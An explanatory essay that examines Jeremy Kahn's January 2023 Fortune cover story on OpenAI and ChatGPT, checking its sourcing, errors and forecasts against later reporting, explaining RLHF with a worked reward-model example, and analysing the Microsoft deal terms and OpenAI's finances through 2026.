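# Jeremy Kahn's January 2023 Fortune cover story on OpenAI and the making of ChatGPT

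## The article, its sources and its reception

On 25 January 2023 the American business magazine Fortune published a long article about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had released the chatbot ChatGPT eight weeks earlier. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described how OpenAI built the chatbot, how Microsoft was paying for the company's work, and why some former staff doubted that OpenAI still put safety first. Jeremy Kahn is Fortune's AI editor. According to his author page, Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn*, he spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining the magazine in 2019, and later wrote the book *Mastering AI* (2024).

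The article went online two days after Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI. Michal Lev-Ram and Jessica Mathews contributed reporting. In print it ran in the February/March 2023 issue under the headline "ChatGPT creates an A.I. frenzy", with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the cover. In the newsstand listing for the print version (Kahn, Lev-Ram and Mathews, 2023), all three reporters have an equal byline and Microsoft is still "poised to invest billions", so the magazine had probably gone to press before the announcement.

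### OpenAI in January 2023

Silicon Valley figures including Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By the time of Kahn's article, it had about 300 staff, and more than a million people had tried ChatGPT within five days of its release.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In training, the network guesses how a passage continues, and a program compares the guess with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its next guess. After a very large number of rounds, the model can write, summarise and answer questions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Kahn used as his example, has about 175 billion of these internal numbers, which he called "statistical connections". Because training rewards likely text, a model can also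 state something false in fluent prose, which researchers call hallucination.

OpenAI's larger aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kahn's cover story described AGI more loosely as "a computer superintelligence". That is a stronger idea, since a machine could do most jobs a little better than people without being vastly more intelligent. Two weeks earlier, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) had stayed much closer to the company's wording.

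Research on this scale costs more than donors had given, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. This was a capped-profit company, in which each investor's return had an upper limit and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported in a Reuters exclusive, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, that the limit was 100 times the investment, or less for later backers. At 100 times, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Venture capitalists found this odd because they depend on rare investments with unlimited returns, and some large firms declined to invest in 2022, though Reuters' sources also mentioned doubts about the valuation and about competition from Google. The nonprofit's board kept control of the business and its intellectual property, although reporters often wrote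 that OpenAI had "converted" into a for-profit company.

In January 2023 OpenAI was involved in two simultaneous transactions that are easy to confuse. Microsoft was putting new capital into the company. Venture firms were buying existing shares from employees and other insiders in a tender offer, an organised sale in which the money goes to the sellers, not the company. According to Mathews and Kahn, the reported $29 billion valuation came from the price in the tender offer. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) applied the same figure to the whole funding round, including Microsoft's money. Either way, the valuation had risen fast. In mid-December a source had told Reuters about a recent share sale that valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

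### What Kahn argued

Kahn compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, the program that introduced most people to the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990. He described OpenAI as a strange company, because its founders had wanted to stop Google from monopolising AGI, yet it had now promised Microsoft most of its profits for years to come. Kahn reported that the turn towards products had divided the staff, and he warned that Microsoft's priorities might crowd out OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's executives replied in the article that they could not learn how people use and misuse AI without releasing it. Kahn also treated Netscape as a warning, because its dominance was brief and OpenAI too might help bring about a future in which it had no part. He ended with what Altman had told an audience that month: the best case was so good that it was hard to imagine, and "I think the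 worst case is lights-out for all of us."

### Where the evidence came from

Kahn's strongest material is financial. Fortune had seen documents showing OpenAI's projected revenue and costs for 2022, its revenue forecasts for the following two years, and how it would divide future profits with its investors. Kahn did not disclose who wrote the documents or who passed them on, but Semafor's sources had described documents sent to prospective investors, and the profit split in Semafor's account matches Fortune's. Such documents are good evidence of the terms on offer but weaker evidence of how the business would perform, since a company selling shares has an incentive to forecast high revenue. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment on the figures.

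Kahn relied on people with a stake in the story for his account of ChatGPT's origin. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told him about the hesitation before the release. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, defended the product strategy, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, denied that safety had become less important. All three spoke on the record and knew the events at first hand, which gives their accounts considerable weight. However, Kahn cited no document or outside witness to support Brockman's account, and he distanced himself slightly from the claim that ChatGPT's success surprised the company by attributing it with the words "its execs insist".

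Most of the criticism of the executives came from former employees whom Kahn did not name. He explained that they had signed nondisclosure agreements and did not want to alienate powerful people connected with OpenAI. He quoted two of them directly and attributed broader claims to "several current and former OpenAI insiders". Readers cannot tell how many people he spoke to, when they left, or whether any had gone to a competitor. Kahn printed OpenAI's reply alongside their most specific charge, which concerned the image generator DALL-E 2.

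Tax records are the easiest of Kahn's sources to check, because American nonprofits must make their returns public. He used them to report that the OpenAI nonprofit received only a fraction of the $1 billion its founding donors had pledged, and that Sutskever earned $1.9 million a year in his first few years there.

Kahn also drew on people outside OpenAI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, predicted a flood of misinformation and doubted that LLMs could be made truthful without a radical redesign. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called AGI "just silly". Maya Horowitz of the security firm Check Point described how her team got ChatGPT to write every phase of a cyberattack. Marc Warner, who runs the London AI company Faculty, did not expect one firm to keep the profits from such a general technology. These people could judge the technology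 or the market, but Kahn did not present any of them as a witness to events inside OpenAI. He took several other points from press reports, including Google's alarm (The New York Times), Microsoft's plans for its search engine Bing (The Information) and the low-paid Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text (Time).

Altman seems not to have given Fortune an interview. Kahn quoted his tweets, his appearance on 12 January at an event run by the venture-capital publication StrictlyVC, and a 2019 interview with Wired, and took a remark from a 2016 New Yorker profile. His portrait of Altman therefore relies on public statements and other people's impressions, including those of Mark Jacobstein, an investor who had worked with Altman at his first company, Loopt. The cover photograph of Altman is also credited to the New York Times. Altman was talking to other journalists at about this time. Bove (2023)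 reported in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* that Forbes published an interview with him on 3 February.

Fortune corrected the article once. An earlier version said Morgan Stanley was offering services built on the OpenAI tools in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The bank did have a project based on OpenAI's technology, but it was not building it on Azure. The article still misstates OpenAI's projected net loss for 2022 as $544.5 million, which is the sum of the costs Kahn had just listed, with no revenue subtracted. *Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*, which Mathews wrote with Kahn's help for Fortune's newsletter Term Sheet two weeks earlier, correctly gives $544.5 million as the cost and "more than $508 million" as the loss.

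### Who reported what first

Much of what the cover story contained about money was already public, and other newsrooms had found a good part of it.

| Information | First report | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecasts of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024 | Dastin and colleagues (Reuters) | 15 December 2022 |
| Valuation of $29 billion in the share sale | The Wall Street Journal | First week of January 2023 |
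| Microsoft's planned $10 billion; the percentages of the profit split; a profit cap in the new deal that varies for each set of investors | Semafor | 9 January 2023 |
| An earlier, undisclosed $2 billion from Microsoft; the dollar amounts of the new deal's caps; OpenAI's costs in 2022 | Fortune | 11 January 2023 |

In their story of 10 January, Mathews and Kahn credited Semafor with the investment figure and the profit split, the Journal with the valuation and Reuters with the $1 billion forecast, and added that Fortune had independently verified the last two. The Term Sheet article repeated the credit to Reuters. In the cover story, Kahn dropped these credits and attributed both the profit split and the forecasts to the documents. That is reasonable for a reporter who has the documents, but someone who read only the magazine could easily mistake Semafor's discovery for Fortune's.

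Fortune's reporting added new information. Until 11 January the public knew of only one Microsoft investment in OpenAI, the $1 billion of 2019. When Microsoft (2023) announced the new deal on 23 January, it referred to "our previous investments in 2019 and 2021", and OpenAI (2023) used almost the same words. Neither company gave the amount of the 2021 investment, but its existence fits what Fortune had found. They gave no exact sum for the new investment either, as Capelouto (2023) pointed out at the time in *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*, so the $10 billion in Kahn's article still depended on leaks.

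By 25 January, most of the deal's terms had been public for two weeks. The cover story broke down the 2022 costs by type. It also included Brockman's account of the release and the former employees' complaints, which the earlier deal stories lacked and which are the better reasons to read it now.

### Reception

Most of the praise came from Fortune itself. On the morning of publication, Meyer and Murray (2023) called the article "today's must-read" in *The upside to A.I. assistants is boundless*, an edition of the magazine's CEO Daily newsletter. Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, endorsed the Netscape comparison but also used it to challenge the investors, asking how a company with $30 million in revenue and over $500 million in expenses could be worth nearly $30 billion and reminding readers what had become of Netscape. In *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We're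 not ready*, the editor-in-chief's letter for the same issue, Shontell (2023) gave a gloomier report from the World Economic Forum in Davos and then directed readers to Kahn's piece.

Fortune also based other stories on the material. A day later Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*, put the "lights-out" remark in a headline. In the 3 February article, Bove called the conflict over OpenAI's identity central to the cover story and made Kahn's evidence sound firmer than it was. Kahn had written that, according to some former employees, changes in strategy and culture "played a role" when a dozen people left to found the rival lab Anthropic. Bove wrote that Kahn had spoken with several former employees who left because of those changes.

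Fortune's Chinese edition published a full translation on 31 January, titled *ChatGPT的幕后故事* ("The story behind ChatGPT") (Kahn, 2023). An editor's note linked it to news that Baidu, the Chinese search company, planned a similar chatbot for March. The translation has some errors. It renders Altman's estimate of the computing cost of each chat, "single-digit cents", as a single-digit percentage, and Marcus's phrase "autocomplete on steroids" as code completion in a development tool called Steroids. It also replaces Altman's metaphor for the worst case, "lights-out for all of us", with a literal statement that we all die.

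There was less response outside the magazine. The South Korean newspaper profile *Sam Altman CEO Who Sparked the AI Chatbot 'ChatGPT' Craze* (Jeong, 2023) drew heavily on Kahn's article for Altman's life, the 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI, and his trips to Seattle to win over Microsoft. Jeong left out the former employees' complaints and cited Bloomberg for the size of the investment.

The earlier story about the deal, published on 11 January, drew more argument. Members of two online forums about the risks of advanced AI quoted long passages from it and discussed whether $10 billion would let OpenAI train far larger models and so bring powerful AI closer. The person who started the discussion added that the point would be much weaker if Microsoft spread the money over several years, and the investment was indeed announced as "multiyear" on 23 January. Members did not mention the cover story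 in that debate.

*One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, an April 2023 survey of research on ChatGPT, cites Semafor for the $10 billion figure and The Wall Street Journal for the $29 billion figure, the outlets that first reported them.

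## How ChatGPT was built and released

According to Kahn, ChatGPT began as an attempt to fix a weakness in GPT-3, an earlier model. GPT-3 was powerful, but users found it hard to get exactly what they wanted from it. One team at OpenAI proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The team thought a chatbot would suit this method because conversation provides constant feedback, and started building one in early 2022.

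Beta testers did not take to the chatbot. Brockman told Kahn that people were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in specific fields, but also ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right training data. Finally, "almost as a Hail Mary", it released the general chatbot to the public. Brockman admitted that he had not known whether this would work.

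### How rankings became a reward

GPT-3 was hard to steer because it had learned to continue web pages rather than follow instructions. It might well respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages list one question after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, changing only some details of how it collected the data.

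To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the model generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine at a time from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers to prompts.

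To see how a ranking becomes a score, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a contractor ranks four answers.

| Rank | Answer | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra, with a sentence of explanation | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | The one word "Canberra" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Sydney, with a confident sentence about its size | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Three more quiz questions | −1 | −1 |

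Ranking four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred answer. If the preferred answer scores d points more than the other, the reward model in effect predicts that a person would choose it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). Before training, the full Canberra answer scores one point less than Sydney, so the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 27%. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and it averages 0.68 over the six pairs before training. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty. With the scores in the last column, the average falls to 0.21, and the predicted chance that a person would prefer the full Canberra answer to Sydney rises to 88%.

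During reinforcement learning, the language model answers a new prompt and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, too much of this training can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from the version trained on demonstrations. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but is a thousand times more likely than it was in that version gets a final score of 2 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 1.3, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

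Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. But they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, not to human values in general.

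ChatGPT's trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They also talked to the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of its messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. Kahn wrote that feedback "in the form of human dialogue" would make it easy for the software to know when it had done a good job, which misleadingly suggests that the chatbot learned from how people replied to it. The reward came from the trainers' rankings of possible replies in those conversations, so a user's thanks for a wrong answer would not count as a reward.

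Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF to work published in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team took the chat interface from WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. Kahn discussed WebGPT near the end of his article, but as a separate version of GPT that might help with accuracy.

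### The error about GPT-3's training data

Kahn wrote that GPT-3 "takes in more than 175 billion statistical connections". "Takes in" is inaccurate because these connections, which researchers call parameters, are part of the model, and training sets their values. ChatGPT ran on a later model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

Kahn made a more serious mistake when he wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on "about two-thirds of the internet", along with all of Wikipedia and two large sets of books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists the sources of the training text.

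| Source | Share of the training mix | Average number of times GPT-3 saw the text |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2, pages collected by following links | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English-language Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 |

The 60% is the share of GPT-3's training examples that came from filtered web pages. Kahn or someone he relied on probably mistook it for a share of the internet. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a sample of the web, and kept 570 gigabytes, or little more than 1%. Training used less than half of what was left. Kahn was right about the two sets of books, but the Wikipedia text came only from the English edition. Brown and colleagues had found that unfiltered web text was of lower quality, so they discarded most of it and trained more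 than once on sources they considered better.

### Why OpenAI released it in November

Brockman gave a similar account to Forbes in February 2023, saying of the chatbot, "None of us were that enamored by it," in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)). Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of specialised tools. They reversed the decision in November because the tools had not caught on inside the company and because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. This supports Kahn's outline only weakly, because Brockman spoke to both publications.

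Other members of the team gave The Verge more detail two years later. They had shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and the researcher Liam Fedus recalled that about 10% of them used it every day. Two friends, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Most testers were as indifferent as Brockman had said, but the team later took the keen minority as a sign that the chatbot could last. The specialised tools under discussion were for meetings, writing and coding, but John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, wanted to keep the chatbot general. According to Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim, Schulman had the deciding vote on an early release. Altman also supported an early release, and both men thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

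Nine days after Kahn's article, a New York Times column by Kevin Roose reported a motive that Kahn had not mentioned, the fear that a competitor would release a chatbot first. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduced the column in full. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings told Roose that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Some executives worried that rivals might upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, and they also thought public feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after staff received the instruction.

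Roose's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Verge repeated the claim about rivals but attributed it to the Times, so its interviews with staff do not confirm it independently. Even so, fear of competition probably hastened the release, because the other motives do not explain the hurry. OpenAI could have collected feedback in January, and some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for a more polished product. Instead, the team cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and spent two weeks preparing the launch, mostly by testing the system for safety problems.

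Roose's column also weakens Kahn's claim that ChatGPT "very nearly never happened". The release was a last resort for a neglected project that OpenAI might otherwise have abandoned. But the company already planned to release other chatbots within a few months, and it had a much stronger model almost ready.

Kahn reported the executives' surprise at ChatGPT's success with some reserve, but it seems to have been genuine. Heaven interviewed the developers for MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* and found that OpenAI had "few expectations" for what staff called a research preview. The Verge described an internal poll in which most employees guessed that the chatbot would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, in a November 2023 passage quoted by Willison (2023), instead reported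 a betting pool on the first week in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, at least 20 times as many as most employees in the poll had guessed. Altman said publicly that he had expected about a tenth of the response, a smaller underestimate than theirs.

### What the board knew

Two members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI later testified that they had learned about ChatGPT from social media. They testified in Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. In 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

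Before the trial, the technology news site GeekWire described depositions (interviews under oath) by the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Neither was told about the launch in advance, and both found out from screenshots. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised, but thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions that affected its mission. She repeated the account in court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson and Lopatto, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, quoted her as explaining that she "was used to the board not being very informed".

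Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been talking about a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines implied. The directors may well have known that OpenAI was working on a chatbot, but nobody seems to have told Toner or McCauley that it was about to release one. Many employees did not know either. According to The Atlantic, staff who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* noted that the Atlantic reporters, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, had interviewed ten current and former employees.

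Altman's description of ChatGPT as a preview is consistent with how his staff saw it at the time. That explains why he might not have thought to tell the board, but it does not answer Toner's complaint. A board can hardly supervise a company's mission if the chief executive alone decides which releases matter, and everyone at OpenAI underestimated how much ChatGPT would matter.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

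Kahn wrote that a cynic might connect the release with OpenAI's fundraising, and he reported the company's answer that the timing was coincidental. The court records show that Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the next investment in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT. They announced the investment less than eight weeks after the launch.

OpenAI was also under pressure to bring in revenue. Mira Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her that reaching this goal was important to keep Microsoft investing. The financial documents Kahn saw projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022.

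None of this proves that anyone chose the date to impress investors. GeekWire's reporters went through more than 200 documents and described no message linking the date to investors, even though Musk's lawyers had selected the filings to support his case. That motive also fits poorly with the product, since ChatGPT was free, OpenAI had no subscription ready, and employees expected only a small audience. GPT-4 would have been a more obvious choice for executives trying to raise the company's valuation. OpenAI's explanation of the date is therefore plausible, but it leaves out the commercial pressure that gave the company a strong reason to find a product people wanted.

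### Kahn's forecasts

Kahn expected OpenAI to release GPT-4 in 2023, "perhaps even imminently". OpenAI released it on 14 March, less than seven weeks after his article appeared.

Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, both investors in OpenAI, predicted that hallucination and bias would be solved within a year. Gary Marcus considered both problems fundamental to LLMs. Murati said only that OpenAI was pursuing several lines of research.

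Hoffman and Khosla were wrong about the date. In December 2024, almost a year after their deadline, ChatGPT's head of product, Nick Turley, told The Verge that hallucinations were still a problem. He said most people should be able to rely on the chatbot like any other tool, but "we're not there yet". Accuracy was one of his team's three priorities for 2025. Chatbots were still presenting false information as fact in 2026.

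OpenAI had explained in the launch post why the problem was difficult, and part of its explanation resembles Marcus's argument that LLMs have no mechanism for tracking the truth. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth", so in the example of the four answers, a contractor who believed Sydney was the capital would have trained the reward model to score a wrong answer above the right one. Training a model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Contractors writing demonstrations could also include a fact the model had not learned, which trained it to make claims it had no basis for.

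Marcus's conclusion that only a new design would help is harder to accept. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3, but human feedback alone roughly halved how often it made up information on tasks such as summarising a given text, from 41% to 21%. That is far from a solution, and Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of bias. Their results suggest that developers can substantially reduce hallucination without redesigning the model. It remains unclear whether they can eliminate it that way, and the failure of a one-year forecast does not prove Marcus right.

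Kahn's last warning was that OpenAI might end up like Netscape, but its user base has kept growing. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 900 million in early 2026. By late July 2026 it had close to one billion, although The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach that number seven months earlier.

OpenAI's lead over other laboratories has been less secure. eWeek's August 2026 article *OpenAI's Reset* cited TIME's figures for annualised revenue, which were above $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman told TIME that "we fell behind where we wanted to be" in product direction and in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Even Khosla, who still has a large stake in OpenAI, told Lazarus that he expected the company with the best model to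 change about every six months. Marc Warner expressed a similar view in Kahn's article, that no single firm would keep the profits. Kahn presented Google as OpenAI's most dangerous competitor and mentioned Anthropic only as the laboratory that a group of OpenAI's staff had left to start.

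## The Microsoft deal and OpenAI's finances

Kahn described the Microsoft deal as a kind of loan, in which OpenAI was "lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that would depend on how quickly OpenAI made money. Readers can now check most of the terms he reported against documents and testimony from the 2026 trial.

### The order of payment

According to the documents Fortune saw, OpenAI, a capped-profit company, would first repay its initial investors' capital. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made a $92 billion profit. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, up to about $150 billion. As each group reached its limit, its share would go to the nonprofit.

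Dividing each amount by the matching percentage gives the profit OpenAI would have needed.

| Stage | Division of profits | Profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| First investors recover their capital | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft recovers $13 billion | Microsoft 75% | 13 / 0.75 = $17.3 billion |
| Microsoft makes $92 billion | Microsoft 49%, other investors and employees 49% | 92 / 0.49 = $187.8 billion |
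| Other investors and employees reach $150 billion | Other investors and employees 49%, nonprofit 51% | 58 / 0.49 = $118 billion |
| All caps reached | Nonprofit 100% | No limit |

Microsoft would therefore reach its cap after OpenAI had made about $205 billion, not counting whatever it owed the first investors. The two 49% shares leave 2%, presumably for the nonprofit, which would have received less than $4 billion by then. Kahn did not say who would get the other 25% while Microsoft was recovering its capital.

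Kahn's cover story also referred to "OpenAI's first investors" without mentioning that it was unclear who they were. The documents used the phrase "first close partners", which, as Fortune had explained in its Term Sheet article of 11 January, could mean Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation or some later group.

### The decade estimate

In *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, published the day before the cover story, Kahn (2023) estimated that Microsoft would need about a decade to collect everything it was due. He assumed that OpenAI would make a profit of $350 million on $1 billion in revenue in 2024, a 35% margin, and that its profit would then double every year. He called these assumptions "hugely optimistic".

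Kahn's arithmetic is correct. Total profit would reach $22 billion by the end of 2029, so Microsoft would recover its $13 billion that year. The total would be $179 billion by the end of 2032 and $358 billion a year later, so OpenAI would pass $205 billion in 2033, the tenth year. But it would have to make $179 billion in profit in 2033 alone. Kahn pointed out that Apple was making about $100 billion a year when he wrote the story.

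It is unclear whether the $92 billion includes Microsoft's original $13 billion in capital. Kahn added the two to get $105 billion, whereas California Insider described $92 billion as the expected overall return. If the $92 billion includes the capital, Microsoft would reach its cap after about $179 billion of profit, right at the end of 2032. Either way, the estimate is still roughly a decade.

### A cap that could grow

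Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the $92 billion figure in court on 11 May 2026. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer questioned him about a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected that return for the company's board. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats the figure as a target rather than a forecast. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

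The court records also confirm Fortune's discovery of an earlier, undisclosed investment. GeekWire found that the companies closed that deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion.

Kahn's article did not include a term from a footnote in the memo, under which the $92 billion would increase by 20% a year from 2025. California Insider reported a further adjustment for inflation. Four increases of 20% would bring the target to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴).

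This makes the loan much harder to repay than Kahn's readers would have thought. The first increase alone would add $18.4 billion. With 75% of profits going to Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed about $24.5 billion in profit in 2025 to keep the outstanding amount from growing. If the increases applied to the whole target, Kahn's assumptions would put the final payment in 2035, only two years later than before, but Microsoft's total profit would be about $684 billion. With slower growth, OpenAI might never have finished repaying the loan.

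In a July 2019 email about the first deal, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it exceeded the size of nine in ten public companies. She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling cloud computing.

### What Microsoft earned in the meantime

As Hood predicted, Microsoft's early money from OpenAI came from computing bills. The profit share probably never paid Microsoft anything, because OpenAI was making heavy losses. Some of the capital Microsoft provided was itself computing. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) cited two people familiar with the deal who said that much of its value would take the form of Azure services. Kahn raised this possibility in his newsletter, but in the cover story he described the $10 billion only as "new capital".

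Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI was about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz. That figure may be old, because his testimony was recorded and OpenAI's leaked accounts show $10.59 billion in research and development payments to Microsoft for 2025 alone.

Kahn's article does not mention a revenue share, which gives a partner a percentage of sales even when the company loses money. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 as part of a 20% share, and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 payment is 20% of about $2.5 billion, well below OpenAI's revenue that year. Some sales may not have counted toward the share, or the companies may have subtracted Microsoft's own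 payments to OpenAI.

The revenue share existed by 2024, but it is unclear whether it was part of the January 2023 deal, and so whether Kahn missed it. In his newsletter he wondered whether Microsoft would pay royalties for using OpenAI's technology, but not whether OpenAI would pay Microsoft a percentage of its sales.

### The loss for 2022

Kahn mistook OpenAI's total expenses of $544.5 million for its net loss. The expenses consisted of $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other items. Subtracting revenue of just under $30 million gives a net loss of about $515 million. Kahn made the same mistake in his newsletter.

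The Term Sheet article reports a loss of "more than $508 million," which also doesn't quite match the cover story. It implies about $36 million in income, some $6 million more than the revenue in the cover story. Interest or other income might explain the difference.

By coincidence, Kahn's wrong figure was close to the loss reported later. The Information's *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* reported the loss, and Fortune (2023) repeated it in August along with revenue of $28 million. These figures imply costs of about $568 million, $24 million more than OpenAI had projected. Alternatively, someone may have confused costs with losses again.

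### Revenue forecasts and results

OpenAI's revenue forecasts were far too low. The company expected $200 million in 2023, but by August it was taking in about $80 million a month. It forecast $1 billion for 2024 and brought in $3.7 billion.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron published the accounts and reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* that the Financial Times independently verified them. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the operating losses, which leave out one-off accounting changes. The 2022 loss may use a different measure.

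| Year | Forecast revenue | Reported revenue | Reported loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Just under $30 million | $28 million | About $540 million | $19 |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | None reported | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |

Kahn had noted that the documents contained no forecast of costs, and this omission mattered more than the revenue forecast. In his newsletter he imagined a profit of $350 million in 2024. OpenAI instead lost 25 times that amount, even though its revenue was nearly four times what he had assumed. Losses have shrunk relative to sales but continue to grow in dollars. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter.

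Many newer reports use annualised revenue, which extends sales over a short period, such as a month, to twelve months. For a growing company, this figure is higher than its revenue over the past year. GeekWire's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 is probably annualised, because the audited revenue was $13.07 billion.

Annualised figures can also conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a rate of almost $70 billion in late September 2026. In December, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that put the rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The two reports therefore differ by almost $20 billion for late September. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the rate, so a difference in method is more likely than a collapse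 in sales. Either figure is at least 50 times the revenue OpenAI had forecast for 2024.

### Who controlled OpenAI

Kahn wrote that the nonprofit board would keep control of OpenAI's intellectual property. He was right about the formal arrangement, but Microsoft already had considerable power to block the board's plans. GeekWire described an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and mergers. Investors' votes were weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its consent. But Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not choose OpenAI's chief executive.

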